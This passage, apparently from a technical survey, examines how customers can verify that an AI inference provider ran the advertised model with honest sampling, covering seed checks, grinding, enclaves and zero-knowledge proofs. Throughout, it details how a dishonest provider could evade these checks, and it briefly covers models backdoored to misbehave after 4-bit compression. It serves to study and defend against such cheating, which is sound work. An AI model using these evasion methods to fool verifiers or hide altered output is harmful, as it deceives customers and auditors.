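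Changing one word is a different matter. Suppose the provider lets the model write the reply with the correct seed, names the paid hotel in place of the one the seed selects, and then lets the model continue with the correct seed. Every token except the name will match. If the name is a single token with a probability of 0.25, it matches by luck a quarter of the time and otherwise produces one positive score. The chance that this score exceeds a limit x is

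P(δ > x) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25e^x)

On Llama with matching hardware, about one honest token in 1,000 scored above 0.12 and one in 10,000 above 1.93, not counting tokens that the sampling filters exclude. The table shows the results if the verifier flags every 300-token reply with a token above one of these limits.

| Limit | Honest replies flagged | Replies with the paid hotel caught |
|---|---|---|
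| 0.12 | 26% | 73% |
| 1.93 | 3% | 30% |

Neither rule is reliable enough to accuse a provider based on one reply. The estimates also treat all positions alike, but honest mismatches are more common where the model is uncertain, such as at the name of a hotel, so a single mismatched name is even weaker evidence.

Checking several replies helps more here than it did with likelihood. If the provider always names the same hotel, about six in 20 replies will exceed the stricter limit because of the name, compared with fewer than one from an honest provider. The verifier does not need to repeat the same question or know which word matters.

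If a careless provider changed the hotel name in a finished reply, the edit could expose more than that one word. The model sampled the later tokens with the original name in its context, so they may no longer match the seed wherever the new name changes its predictions.

### What the verifier needs

The verifier needs the model's weights, the full prompt, the seed, and the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. It must also replicate the provider's sampling code exactly, because code that turned the seed into noise differently would make honest text look forged. Sampling code is usually only a few dozen lines long, and vLLM's is public. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that companies serving open models adopt a standard sampler, or at least offer one alongside their own.

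With these, a check takes one prefill pass per reply, far less computation than generating the 100 new replies per prompt that the rank test requires. The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also emphasises that Karvonen and colleagues' method works on old traffic. A customer who has kept the prompt, reply, seed and settings can have the reply checked months later if they become suspicious.

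Speculative decoding complicates the replay because a token can be an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token that the large model adds after accepting the whole draft. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check in which the provider records which of these happened at each position and the verifier runs both the draft model and the large model. They did not test it, and other variants of speculative decoding would need their own versions of the check.

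The check also depends on having the exact tokens. Many services return only text, which the verifier must split into tokens again, and the new split may differ from the original. If one word becomes two tokens instead of one, every later token is compared with the wrong random draw, and an honest reply may look forged from that point on.

### Spot checks at temperature zero

A verifier doesn't need the seed if it asks for replies at temperature 0. The noise then drops out of the formula, and the score is the highest logit minus the logit of the claimed token. In the three-token example, A scores 0, B scores 1.25 and C scores 1.95.

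Karvonen and colleagues used this form of the check to audit five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran the same 2,000 prompts on their own four versions of the model: uncompressed, with 8-bit weights, with an 8-bit cache and with 4-bit weights. They used the average scores of these versions as a scale for judging the five services.

The software package *token-difr* runs such audits. It sends 100 prompts to a provider, collects up to 200 tokens for each, and uses a second provider, Fireworks by default, to compute the probability the model gives each token. An audit typically costs less than two cents, and the match rate varies by about 0.1 percentage points between runs. The verifier does not need a graphics processor but has to trust Fireworks. The package's documentation suggests testing Fireworks against the model maker's own service or against replies from a local copy of the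 model.

Match rates are generally above 95%, and the documentation lists typical reasons for lower ones.

| Cause | Typical fall in the match rate |
|---|---|
| Different hidden instructions | 5–20% |
| Different prompt format | 1–5% |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 1–3% |
| Splitting the text into tokens again | 1–3% |
| Different model | 20% or more |

Forced text from a small model would fall in the last row, unless the provider answers temperature-0 requests honestly and forges only its other responses.

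### Use and further tests in 2026

Ordinary practice is far from the full check. The documentation of *token-difr* version 0.1.1 includes an example of a check at temperature 1 with a known seed. Version 0.1.2 added audits of commercial providers but restricts them to temperature 0, because providers have not standardised their seeds. The seeded check has so far been practical mainly where one organisation sets the rules for everyone, as Prime Intellect did in SYNTHETIC-2, where it reproduced its volunteers' random draws.

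*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, also presented at ICML 2026, tested Token-DiFR on a different attack. Someone who controls a model's weights can prepare them so that the model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously after compression to 4 bits, for instance by writing insecure code. On three small models, Token-DiFR flagged both malicious and honest 4-bit versions, because the verifier compared them with a full-precision reference. Comparing each 4-bit model with an honest 4-bit baseline instead flagged every malicious version and no honest one. The experiment confirms that the choice of baseline matters, but it tested altered weights and provides no evidence about forced text.

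Other work in 2026 tried to remove the numerical noise that makes single replies hard to judge. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that fixes the seed and the order of every operation, and records the seed and sampling settings in a receipt. Two machines with H100 processors ran 1,000 prompts, and their logits and tokens matched exactly in all 10,000 runs. Between an A100 and an H100, the logits differed by about one part in ten million, so the service needs a separate group of verifiers for each type of processor.

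*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), may lift that restriction. MIRI found that the rounding decisions behind such differences are predictable and that software simulating the processor can reproduce them. A verifier could then obtain the provider's exact numbers without owning the same hardware.

With exact replay, the verifier no longer has to allow for near ties, so a single token that differs from the replay shows that the provider did not follow the declared procedure. If the seed is fixed in advance, the paid hotel would pass only in the one case in four where the seed selects it anyway.

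## After seed checks: who picks the seed and what choice the provider keeps

A provider who chooses the seed can get the paid hotel past a seed check every time. It generates replies with new seeds until the model names that hotel, then sends that reply and reports its seed. Security researchers call this grinding. The verifier's replay matches at every position, and the fingerprints and likelihood are normal, because the advertised model wrote the reply with that seed. A seed check therefore prevents grinding only if the provider cannot choose the seed after seeing the result.

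### How many tries a chosen answer takes

If the model gives an answer with probability P, the provider needs 1/P tries on average to get it, which is four for the hotel and 20 for an answer the model gives 5% of the time. For the 5% answer, 20 tries succeed 64% of the time and 59 succeed 95% of the time. At the hypothetical price of $10 per million generated tokens, twenty 300-token replies cost six cents. The provider can generate the replies in parallel, so the customer doesn't have to wait longer, and can stop each one as soon as it names the wrong hotel.

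The number of tries grows quickly when the provider needs several specific outcomes in the same reply. Getting five independent choices, each with a probability of 0.25, takes 4^5, or 1,024, tries on average. Getting one exact text of 100 tokens, with an average surprisal of 0.80 nats per token, has a probability of e^−80 and would take about 5 × 10^34 tries, which is infeasible. Grinding therefore suits a provider who wants a reply to make a particular recommendation but doesn't care how it is worded.

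A provider can more easily find a seed that produces an exact text if the text is very predictable. A provider who already has the text can run it through the model once, keep the logits, and test seeds against them without running the model again. On Qwen3-30B, honest text averaged 0.27 nats per token. A 100-token text with that average has a probability of e^−27, or about one in 5 × 10^11. A provider who could test ten million seeds a second would need about 15 hours. At 300 tokens, the probability falls to e^−81 and the search becomes infeasible.

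*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly assumes trusted randomness. The random numbers must be tied to a particular request, nobody may choose or bias them, and an auditor must be able to check the number of retries. Without this, according to the paper, many kinds of manipulation look the same as ordinary chance. The provider's manipulation would then be detectable only as a pattern across many replies.

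### Taking the choice away from the provider

The simplest remedy is for the customer to send the seed with the request. vLLM already accepts a seed for each request, and Karvonen and colleagues say other providers would have to do the same before anyone could check replies at ordinary temperatures.

This gives the choice to the customer, who can grind too. With an open model, a customer could try seeds on their own hardware until the model produced something embarrassing, then send the request with that seed and publish the provider's reply as verified output. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving cryptographically that a model produced a reply, limits this choice only slightly. Its seed is a hash of the prompt, a commitment to the weights, the sampling settings and a nonce (a single-use random number that the customer supplies). The provider chooses none of these after the request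 arrives. But a customer who has the open weights knows all the inputs to the hash and can try one nonce after another.

Alternatively, the provider can pick the seed and publish its hash, which commits the provider to that seed without revealing it. The provider discloses the seed after replying. It must publish the hash before it sees the prompt, or it could first try seeds until one gave the output it wanted. Even then, it can prepare for prompts it expects. If thousands of travellers ask the same question about Paris, the provider can try about four seeds and commit to one that makes the model name the paid hotel. It could also commit to many seeds and use whichever suits each request, unless the rules assign every seed to a request in advance.

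Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, found the same weakness in the random draw that decides which parts of a computation an auditor will check. When the draw depended only on the provider's own commitment, a cheater could discard a commitment that gave an unfavorable draw and try another. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They propose accepting only one commitment per request and making the draw afterward, using a fresh nonce from the auditor or an agreed round of a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. They warn that a provider who can register several commitments, or choose among past beacon rounds, can again pick a favorable draw. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) describes a protocol with similar safeguards. It ties each sample to a context, such as a session and a particular client, and lets the verifier set the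 earliest block at which sampling may take place.

The provider and the customer can both contribute to the randomness. The provider commits once to a secret key for all requests, and the customer sends a fresh nonce with each one. A cryptographic function of the key, the nonce and the position in the reply produces the random numbers. The provider fixed the key before the nonce arrived, so it cannot steer the result, and the customer cannot predict the result without the key. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends hashing the seed with a secret key in this way. However, a verifier needs the key to replay the draw, so the provider must trust the verifier with it, publish it after retiring it, or prove cryptographically that it used the right one.

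Song adds a second nonce, which the provider draws again for each attempt. This stops customers from repeating their own nonce to probe a secret model's logits, but it lets the provider grind again. Song explicitly leaves this grinding outside the system's guarantees.

| Source of the seed | What the provider can do | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports it afterwards | Retry until it likes the answer | Nothing |
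| Customer sends it | Refuse requests with unwelcome seeds | Search for a seed that gives a chosen answer |
| Provider commits before the request | Prepare for expected prompts, or refuse | Nothing |
| Provider's committed key and customer's nonce | Refuse requests with unwelcome nonces | Nothing |

A provider can also grind, more slowly, by refusing requests. Suppose it returns a "server busy" error whenever the seed selects a hotel other than the paid one, and the customer retries with a new nonce each time. The paid hotel will come up after three errors on average, and an answer with a 5% probability after 19. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send the nonce only after the provider has committed to answering. Customers could also resend the same nonce after an error, which follows Lim and Yong's advice to tie every retry to the original request.

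### Room at near-ties

A provider with no say over the seed can still exploit the verifier's tolerance for numerical noise. It can let the model answer normally and switch to the paid hotel only when the seed came close to selecting it. If the verifier accepts any token with a score up to 0.12, the provider can name the paid hotel 27% of the time instead of 25% without exceeding the limit. With a limit of 1.93, it can do so 70% of the time. The verifier can't just adopt the lower limit, because doing so would flag too many honest replies.

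More precise arithmetic gives the provider less room to steer the output. Song derives an upper bound on how often a provider could steer its system to a particular token. With 16-bit logits at temperature 1, the bound for the paid hotel is between about 31% and 43%, depending on the rounding error. With 32-bit logits, it is 25.2%. These figures assume that no similar token shares the hotel's probability group in Song's sampler. Lower temperatures give the provider more room again, because they magnify small differences between logits.

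The provider can also exploit near-ties elsewhere in the reply, because changing one word can change what the model writes next. In the experiments for *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. A 300-token reply would have about six such positions. With two acceptable tokens at each, the provider could generate about 64 versions of the reply and send the one it preferred. The paper also proves that requiring replies to be likely enough given their seeds limits how much information a provider can hide in them.

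The provider can get different outputs without editing anything, by running the same request several times and letting rounding change the result. In the Thinking Machines experiment at temperature 0, eight of 1,000 runs produced "New York City", so a provider who preferred that wording could have got it in about 125 tries. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports a similar test in which OpenAI's 4o-mini answered one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. In a branching tree of the replies, about 5% of the points had two continuations and 0.2% had more.

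The paper describes a strict remedy in which a separate trusted machine holds the key and computes each random number from the key, the seed and all the text so far. The machine releases the number for the next position only after the provider has committed to the current token, so the provider cannot look ahead to see where each side of a near-tie leads. Exact replay, as in EigenAI and the MIRI work, would instead remove the tolerance that makes near-ties useful to the provider.

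### Selective honesty and random checks

None of these safeguards helps if the provider follows the rules only when it expects a check, which Karvonen and colleagues call selective cheating. The provider can recognize a check from a temperature of 0, a familiar benchmark question, an account that belongs to an auditor, or the presence of a seed if only auditors send one.

The solution is to check ordinary traffic and choose which replies to test only after the provider has sent them. Every request needs a seed and a record of its settings, because any reply may be tested. The customer should keep its own copy of each reply. Otherwise a dishonest provider could send a forged reply and log what the model would have said, a trick that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers.

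If the provider forges a fraction f of its replies and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of examining at least one forgery is

1 − (1 − f)^n

This is also the chance of catching the provider, if the verifier recognises every forgery it examines.

| Fraction forged | 100 checks | 460 checks | 1,000 checks | 5,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
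| 0.1% | 10% | 37% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 39% |

A verifier needs about 460 checks to catch a 1% forgery rate with 99% confidence, whether the provider sends ten thousand replies a day or ten million.

The assumption that the verifier recognises forgeries is reasonable for text written entirely by a small model, but not for a single changed word. With the limit of 1.93 on Llama, the seed check flags 3% of honest replies and 30% of replies changed to name the paid hotel. If the provider changes the hotel in 1% of its replies, the verifier flags about 3.3% of all replies, up from 3%. Detecting that difference with 5% false alarms and 5% misses takes roughly 40,000 checks, compared with a few hundred if the verifier recognised forgeries.

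Random checks also tend to miss forgeries aimed at one customer. If a provider sends a million replies a day and forges all 100 replies to that customer, 5,000 random checks across all traffic would probably miss them. The customer would find a forgery by checking any one of its own replies.

The provider must not be able to predict or influence the selection. In VeriLLM, each machine publishes a commitment to its internal states, and a hash of all the commitments determines which positions the verifiers check. Wang and colleagues argue that no participant can predict these positions when it commits. But if the commitments are visible as they arrive, the last machine to commit could prepare several slightly different commitments, compute the hash that each would produce, and publish the one that leads to the most convenient positions. Lim and Yong propose using a nonce that an outsider reveals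 after all the commitments are in, which would prevent this.

### Speculative decoding

A provider can also use a small model's text legitimately, through speculative decoding. The large model processes several of the small model's tokens in one pass, much as in the attack, but its probabilities then determine which tokens are kept.

The engine accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the small model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(p − q, 0). Suppose the small model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, as before.

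| Token | Drafted | Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Added as replacement | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The engine rejects a third of the Bs and half of the Cs, so it rejects 20% of all drafts. The small model proposes only A too rarely, so every replacement is an A. The resulting tokens follow the large model's distribution exactly. This works for any pair of models. Accepted drafts contribute min(p, q) to each token's probability and replacements contribute max(p − q, 0), which add up to p.

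After a rejection, the engine discards the rest of the draft, because it followed a token that is no longer in the text. If the engine accepts the whole draft, the large model adds one more token. With drafts of four tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average instead of one.

A forger who runs a small model's text through the large model skips the acceptance step, and so would return C 20% of the time in this example, twice as often as it should appear. The forger also couldn't plausibly claim that the large model happened to accept every token of a reply the small model wrote. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the chance of accepting 300 drafted tokens in a row is about 10^−29, and even at 98% it is only 0.2%.

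Speculative decoding is therefore not forgery if every final token obeys the agreed sampling rule, whichever model proposed it. Song also considers it legitimate for a cheap model to generate text that the real model then processes, if all the final tokens comply. Some faster variants accept any draft to which the large model assigns a high enough probability. These variants change the output distribution, so the customer would have to agree to them, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that they can also leave more room for hidden information.

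### Replaying a speculative reply

Ordinary speculative decoding preserves the large model's distribution but not the token that a given seed would select. Suppose the seed's Gumbel noise would make the large model select B, but the small model drafts A, which the engine always accepts in this example. A verifier who replays the seed as if the large model had sampled alone would find a mismatch. If the draft uses unrelated random numbers, an honest reply looks like one generated with the wrong seed, and on Llama, wrong-seed replies matched at only 76% of positions.

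Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check for this case that relies on the provider labeling each token as an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra. The verifier estimates how probable each token is given its label, the seed and some numerical noise. The draft model is usually small, so also running it adds little computation to the check.

The provider must not be free to choose the labels. Suppose the small model drafts C and the random number for the acceptance decision is 0.8. The engine accepts C only if that number is below p/q, which is 0.5, so the verifier should reject a reply that labels C as accepted. The verifier must therefore replay the acceptance decision as well as the token. The provider must also commit to a draft model in advance. Any draft model gives the right distribution, but different ones can produce different tokens from the same seed. If five draft models gave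 independent results, the provider would have a 76% chance of finding one that led to the paid hotel.

The two sides also have to agree on which random number belongs to which decision. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes an engine that computes each number from the request's seed and the token's position in the text. The engine keeps separate streams for drafts, acceptance decisions and samples from the large model, so the numbers do not depend on where one draft ends and the next begins. It does this to speed up generation by preparing likely drafts in advance, but a verifier could use the same scheme to reproduce the draws.

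Another form of speculative decoding, described in *ReAnchor* (2026), avoids most of these difficulties. The engine samples a token from the large model at every drafted position, keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, and uses the large model's token there. If the large model's samples use the agreed seed, the reply is the same as the large model would produce alone, apart from rounding differences, so the ordinary seed check works without labels or a copy of the draft model.

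This method can accept fewer draft tokens. In the three-token example, independent samples from the two models agree only 43% of the time, compared with the usual rule's 80% acceptance rate. If both models use the same Gumbel noise, they agree 79% of the time. Song allows speculative decoding with shared random draws, and gives a computer-checked proof that it selects the same tokens as ordinary generation from the same logits. The provider can then use any draft model, because the choice affects only how fast the reply is generated.

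## 2026: models whose weights and reasoning the customer cannot see

Replaying a seed requires a reference model, which only the provider has when the model is closed. Customers cannot recompute logits, fingerprints or likelihoods, so knowing the seed would not help them. In 2026, researchers studied audits of whether a provider's account is plausible, enclaves that attest to a computation, and cryptographic proofs that a customer can check on an ordinary computer. Many of these methods show only that the right computation took place, so forced text passes them for the same reason it passes a fingerprint check.

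### What the customer is missing

Even leaked weights would not solve the problem, because the model's internal state at any position depends on every earlier token. Suppose a provider puts 2,000 tokens of its own instructions before the customer's question, and the model then writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 300-token answer. A customer who knows only the question and the answer lacks nearly all the text that determined the answer's probabilities.

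Song considers fingerprints and seed replay effective for a verifier who has the weights, the full context and the seed, but customers of a closed model have none of these. Cai and colleagues likewise note that comparing log probabilities cannot work for proprietary models.

The customer can still compare the text of many replies, as the audits of relays did. But those audits used the model maker's own API as the reference, and if the maker is the suspect, nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of the model to compare against.

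### Billing for reasoning that no model generated

Hidden reasoning also gives a provider a motive to invent text, because some providers charge for every reasoning token but show the customer only a summary. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three systems for auditing such bills by acting as a provider that reports more tokens than the model generated.

One system, CoIn, requires the provider to divide the reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commit to them with a hash tree. An auditor then examines some of the blocks. Small models score how well the tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the final answer, and the auditor accepts the bill if the scores look normal. Hoque and colleagues tried eight ways of padding the reasoning.

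| Padding | Mean increase in reported tokens |
|---|---|
| Copies of the whole reasoning | 1,469% |
| The same copies, altered so that no two blocks have the same hash | 687% |
| New blocks written by a small model | 770% |

These figures count only padding that passed both of CoIn's acceptance tests. An increase of 1,469% would raise a $100 bill to $1,569. The hashes stop the provider from changing the blocks later, and the scores measure whether the blocks fit the subject, but neither is evidence that the model generated them.

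Another system, PALACE, estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, and flags bills that are far from the estimate. It learns from examples the provider supplies. Hoque and colleagues corrupted some of those examples, which raised PALACE's estimates by an average of 247% when the answer contained a chosen phrase.

The remaining system is a statistical test for services that show the full reasoning. The same text can often be divided into tokens in more than one way, so a provider can overstate the token count without changing a word. The test keeps a running score and multiplies it after each reply by a factor that is above 1 if the reported count is higher than expected and below 1 if it is lower. Small understatements can therefore hide a large overstatement. If nine replies each contribute a factor of 0.9, the score falls to 0.39, and a tenth reply can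 contribute a factor of 2.5 without raising it above 1. Hoque and colleagues overstated the total token count by 50.85% in this way without crossing the test's threshold.

Choosing CoIn's scoring model only after the provider had committed to its blocks cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. But a better score still measures plausibility, and Hoque and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires verifying the generation itself. Even tamper-proof hardware would not be enough if it only counted the tokens it received, because it would also sign a receipt for invented reasoning.

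A forced pass would also defeat a stricter audit in which the auditor had the weights and demanded an activation fingerprint for every reasoning token. The provider could produce the fingerprints by running the padded tokens through the large model in prefill. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, this would cost the provider $2.50 per million tokens, and the customer would pay for them as generated tokens.

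### What trusted hardware signs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, runs code in isolation, so even the machine's owner should not be able to change the code or read its memory. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for. This signature is called an attestation, and a customer who knows the hash of the right software can check it.

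*AEX* (2026), which proposes a way to sign API traffic, describes hardware attestation as evidence of what code is running, with no built-in connection to a language model API's requests and replies. The software in the enclave has to add that connection. In the design described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave signs a hash of the system prompt, the committed inputs, the attested model and the output.

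Such a signature covers token selection if the enclave runs the sampler as well as the model, because the enclave then picks every token itself and the provider cannot substitute others. If the enclave also accepts the beginning of a reply from outside, as in prefilling, the signature has to record which tokens came from outside. An enclave that only processes finished text would sign forced text too, because its software would have run as specified.

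The signed hash in that design has no separate entry for a random seed. If the enclave draws fresh random numbers each time, the provider can rerun the prompt until it gets a signed reply that names the paid hotel. The software could prevent this by deriving the numbers from the customer's nonce and a key that stays inside the enclave.

Running the whole model in an enclave adds little overhead on hardware that supports it. Cai and colleagues measured the overhead for Llama-3-8B on one H100 processor.

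| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, normal | Tokens per second, enclave | First token, normal | First token, enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 99 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| 64 | 971 | 943 | 68 ms | 79 ms |

The enclave reduced throughput by 15.4% for a single request but only 2.9% for 64, which is closer to how a commercial service operates.

In return, according to Song, the customer has to trust the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing or power use. Song also notes that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

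Physical attacks are a particular concern because the suspected provider may own the machines. In October 2025, the TEE.fail paper showed that a device placed between a server's processor and its memory could recover keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. A provider with such a key could sign an attestation for software that never ran in an enclave.

### Recomputing samples in an enclave

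Many large models do not fit in the memory of an ordinary processor's enclave. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE, which runs the model on normal hardware and uses an enclave only for later checks.

The provider divides the model's layers into groups. For each request, it stores the internal values at the boundaries between groups and sends hashes of those values to the customer. The customer picks a group to check. An enclave at the provider's site loads that group's weights, recomputes the group's output from the stored input, and compares the result with the stored output. The customer learns only whether the check passed, so the weights stay secret.

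Recording the values slowed replies by 4% to 15% in the two language models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The recorded values took up 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes per request, and a check took 6 to 27 seconds.

The comparison must allow for rounding errors, and with bf16 numbers the tolerance was too wide. Jin and colleagues found that small changes to the values at the boundaries could alter the model's prediction while staying within or near the range of errors an honest provider would produce. A provider could use such changes to steer a reply without changing the sampler. The researchers think a provider would rarely have time to compute them while a customer waits, but they do not treat this as a guarantee. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers.

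AFTUNE recomputes the model's forward pass, but the paper does not describe any check of the sampler or its seed. For a greedy reply, the recomputed logits determine the next token, so an enclave could compare that token with the one the customer received. At ordinary temperatures, the logits alone do not determine the token, so forced text passes the check whichever group the customer picks. An enclave could detect forced text by also rerunning the sampler with its seed. This would take little extra computation, since checking the last group already produces the logits.

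### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. A provider could publish a commitment to its weights and then prove that those weights produce given logits from a given text. The customer could check the proof without the weights or special hardware. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such proofs to expose providers who secretly serve smaller models.

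Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. Song reports that zkGPT took 21.8 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2, and that an earlier system took 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. FlashProve, an open-source system from 2026, takes about 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient prefill. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's system was limited to 16,000 tokens and to integer arithmetic in the matrix multiplications.

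Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol that is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on one forward pass of Llama-2-7B, but less secure. Lim and Yong proved only a sample of the computation. For Llama-2-70B, they proved 5 of 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds. They do not claim that a sample this small authenticates a whole reply, or that their implementation is zero-knowledge.

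Many of these systems also prove the output of a slightly different model from the one that runs, because their proofs need a version that uses integer arithmetic. In Lim and Yong's tests, the integer version had the same top choice as the original at only about 85% of 334,705 positions. An honest provider that served the original could therefore be unable to prove its own reply.

A provider that forces text can still truthfully prove that the committed weights produce certain logits from that text. To rule out forced text, the statement it proves must also include the rule that turns logits and random numbers into the next token.

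### How FlashProve-Next works

Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, includes that rule and checks the arithmetic that the provider's engine really used.

1. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions, sampling rule and secret sampling key. It also proves that the commitment is well formed.
2. The customer sends a fresh nonce with each request, which stops the provider from reusing an old reply and its proof. The provider adds its own nonce.
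3. The model answers on ordinary hardware while software records its internal values. The provider commits to this record, including the hidden reasoning, with a tree of hashes.
4. A hash of the commitments, the request and the visible reply selects which parts the provider must prove. By default there are 105 checks on the processing of the input, 105 on the computation behind the generated tokens, and 105 on the choice of tokens.
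5. In a computation check, the provider proves that a recorded output follows from the recorded input and the committed weights, within a margin for rounding. In a token check, it proves that the token could have won the draw, given the logits and the random numbers that the key and nonces produce.
6. The customer verifies the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights, the hidden instructions or the reasoning.

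The computation checks treat input and generation separately because a long prompt could otherwise hide cheating in the generation. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation accounts for only about 5% of the computation. A provider could generate the whole reply with a cheap model, and about 95% of the computation would still be correct.

### Why a threshold of one half needs 105 checks

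A provider can generate text with a cheap model and then run it through the real one, which Song calls laundering. This text passes the computation checks, but the token checks can expose it because every token that the committed rule would not have allowed counts as a violation.

The guarantee applies only above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default for both computation and tokens. Song writes that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still be accepted.

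If a fraction s of the tokens break the rule, k random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − s)^k. When half the tokens are wrong, seven checks would catch the provider 99% of the time. Song uses many more because the provider can keep changing a random value in its commitment until it gets a favorable set of checks.

Song allows for 2^64 attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2^−40. Half of that chance is reserved for other ways to break the proof, which leaves

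2^64 × (1 − s)^k ≤ 2^−41, or (1 − s)^k ≤ 2^−105

With s = 0.5, k is 105. With s = 0.1, k has to be at least 105 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.9), which rounds up to 691.

| Threshold | Token checks | Checks of all kinds | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

### Forced text below the threshold

A threshold of one half is high for forced text, because many of its tokens match the expected ones by chance. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, text with the right distribution but the wrong seed differed from the expected tokens at only 24% of positions on Llama 3.1 8B and 15% on Qwen3-30B. Text from a 4-bit copy of the model with the right seed differed at about 8%.

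These replies fall outside Song's guarantee, but they would not pass automatically. The proof fails if any checked token breaks the rule, so the provider has to keep trying until the checks miss every violation.

Song also describes a variant that limits these attempts. The provider first sends a hash of its finished record, and the customer or an auditor then sends an unpredictable seed that selects the checks. This variant needs only 51 token checks. The table compares the two, assuming the earlier match rates carry over to Song's slightly different sampler.

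| Tokens that break the rule | Average attempts to pass 105 checks | Chance of passing 51 checks, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6,300 | 1 in 70 |
| 15% | 26 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 24% | 3 trillion | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 50% | 4 × 10^31 | 1 in 2 × 10^15 |

At ten million attempts a second, 26 million attempts would take less than three seconds, and three trillion would take almost four days. The variant with an outside seed therefore protects much better against forced text, even though it makes fewer checks.

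Hidden reasoning weakens both versions, because the token checks cover the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose the model samples 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and the provider then forces a 300-token answer in which 72 tokens break the rule. Those 72 are only 2.2% of the 3,300 tokens, so the 105 checks would miss them all about one time in ten, and the 51 checks about one time in three. Checking the visible answer separately would prevent this dilution.

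Song explicitly excludes small edits by a provider who has run the full computation. If one token in a 300-token reply breaks the rule, 105 checks miss it 70% of the time. Replacing one hotel's name with another therefore falls outside the guarantee.

In an end-to-end test on Qwen3-0.6B, the system accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of tampering, including compressed weights, skipped layers and an altered reply. The test did not include running a cheap model's text through the committed model.

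### What the proofs cost

Song's full proof, with 315 checks, covered a sequence of 152 tokens on Qwen3-0.6B, only 10 of which were part of the visible answer. The proof took 3,878 seconds to produce on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as the 3.84 seconds it took to generate the reply. It was 150 megabytes, and an ordinary processor verified it in 12 seconds.

A faster version took 450 seconds to prove a reply from the same model, or 570 seconds including preparation, and produced a proof of about 8 megabytes. It used the outside seed, 153 checks instead of 315, new proving software and a different graphics card, so the comparison does not show how much of the speedup came from the software. The total time was still about 103 times the generation time. Song also ran this version on a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six checks.

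Because each proof takes so much computation, Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies, which would roughly double a provider's computing bill. A single forged reply would usually go undetected because so few replies would be checked.

The guarantee also does not cover some ways of saving computation. On long texts, a provider could skip attention to earlier tokens that have very little influence. In Song's measurements on texts of 32,768 tokens, an ideal version of this shortcut could save 33% to 37% of the computation and stay within the rounding margin.

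### The choice that rounding leaves

Tokens inside the rounding margin count as compliant, so extra checks cannot stop a provider from choosing among them. Song's sampler divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens, draws a bucket, and then draws a token within it. The provider can get a particular token with a probability of at most about

(1 + 2δ)π + δβ

where π is the token's honest probability, β is the probability of its whole bucket, and δ measures the rounding margin. At temperature 1, δ is between 0.08 and 0.24 if the engine computes logits in bf16, and about 0.0025 if it uses the 32-bit format fp32. This is the source of the bounds given earlier for the paid hotel.

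The second term adds more to the bound for rare words. Suppose the model would choose a word once in 1,000 replies, and the word shares a bucket with others whose combined probability is 0.7. The bound is between 6% and 17% with bf16 and 0.3% with fp32. Song's design therefore requires fp32 logits. Using them, along with more precise addition inside the model, reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7% on Qwen3-0.6B.

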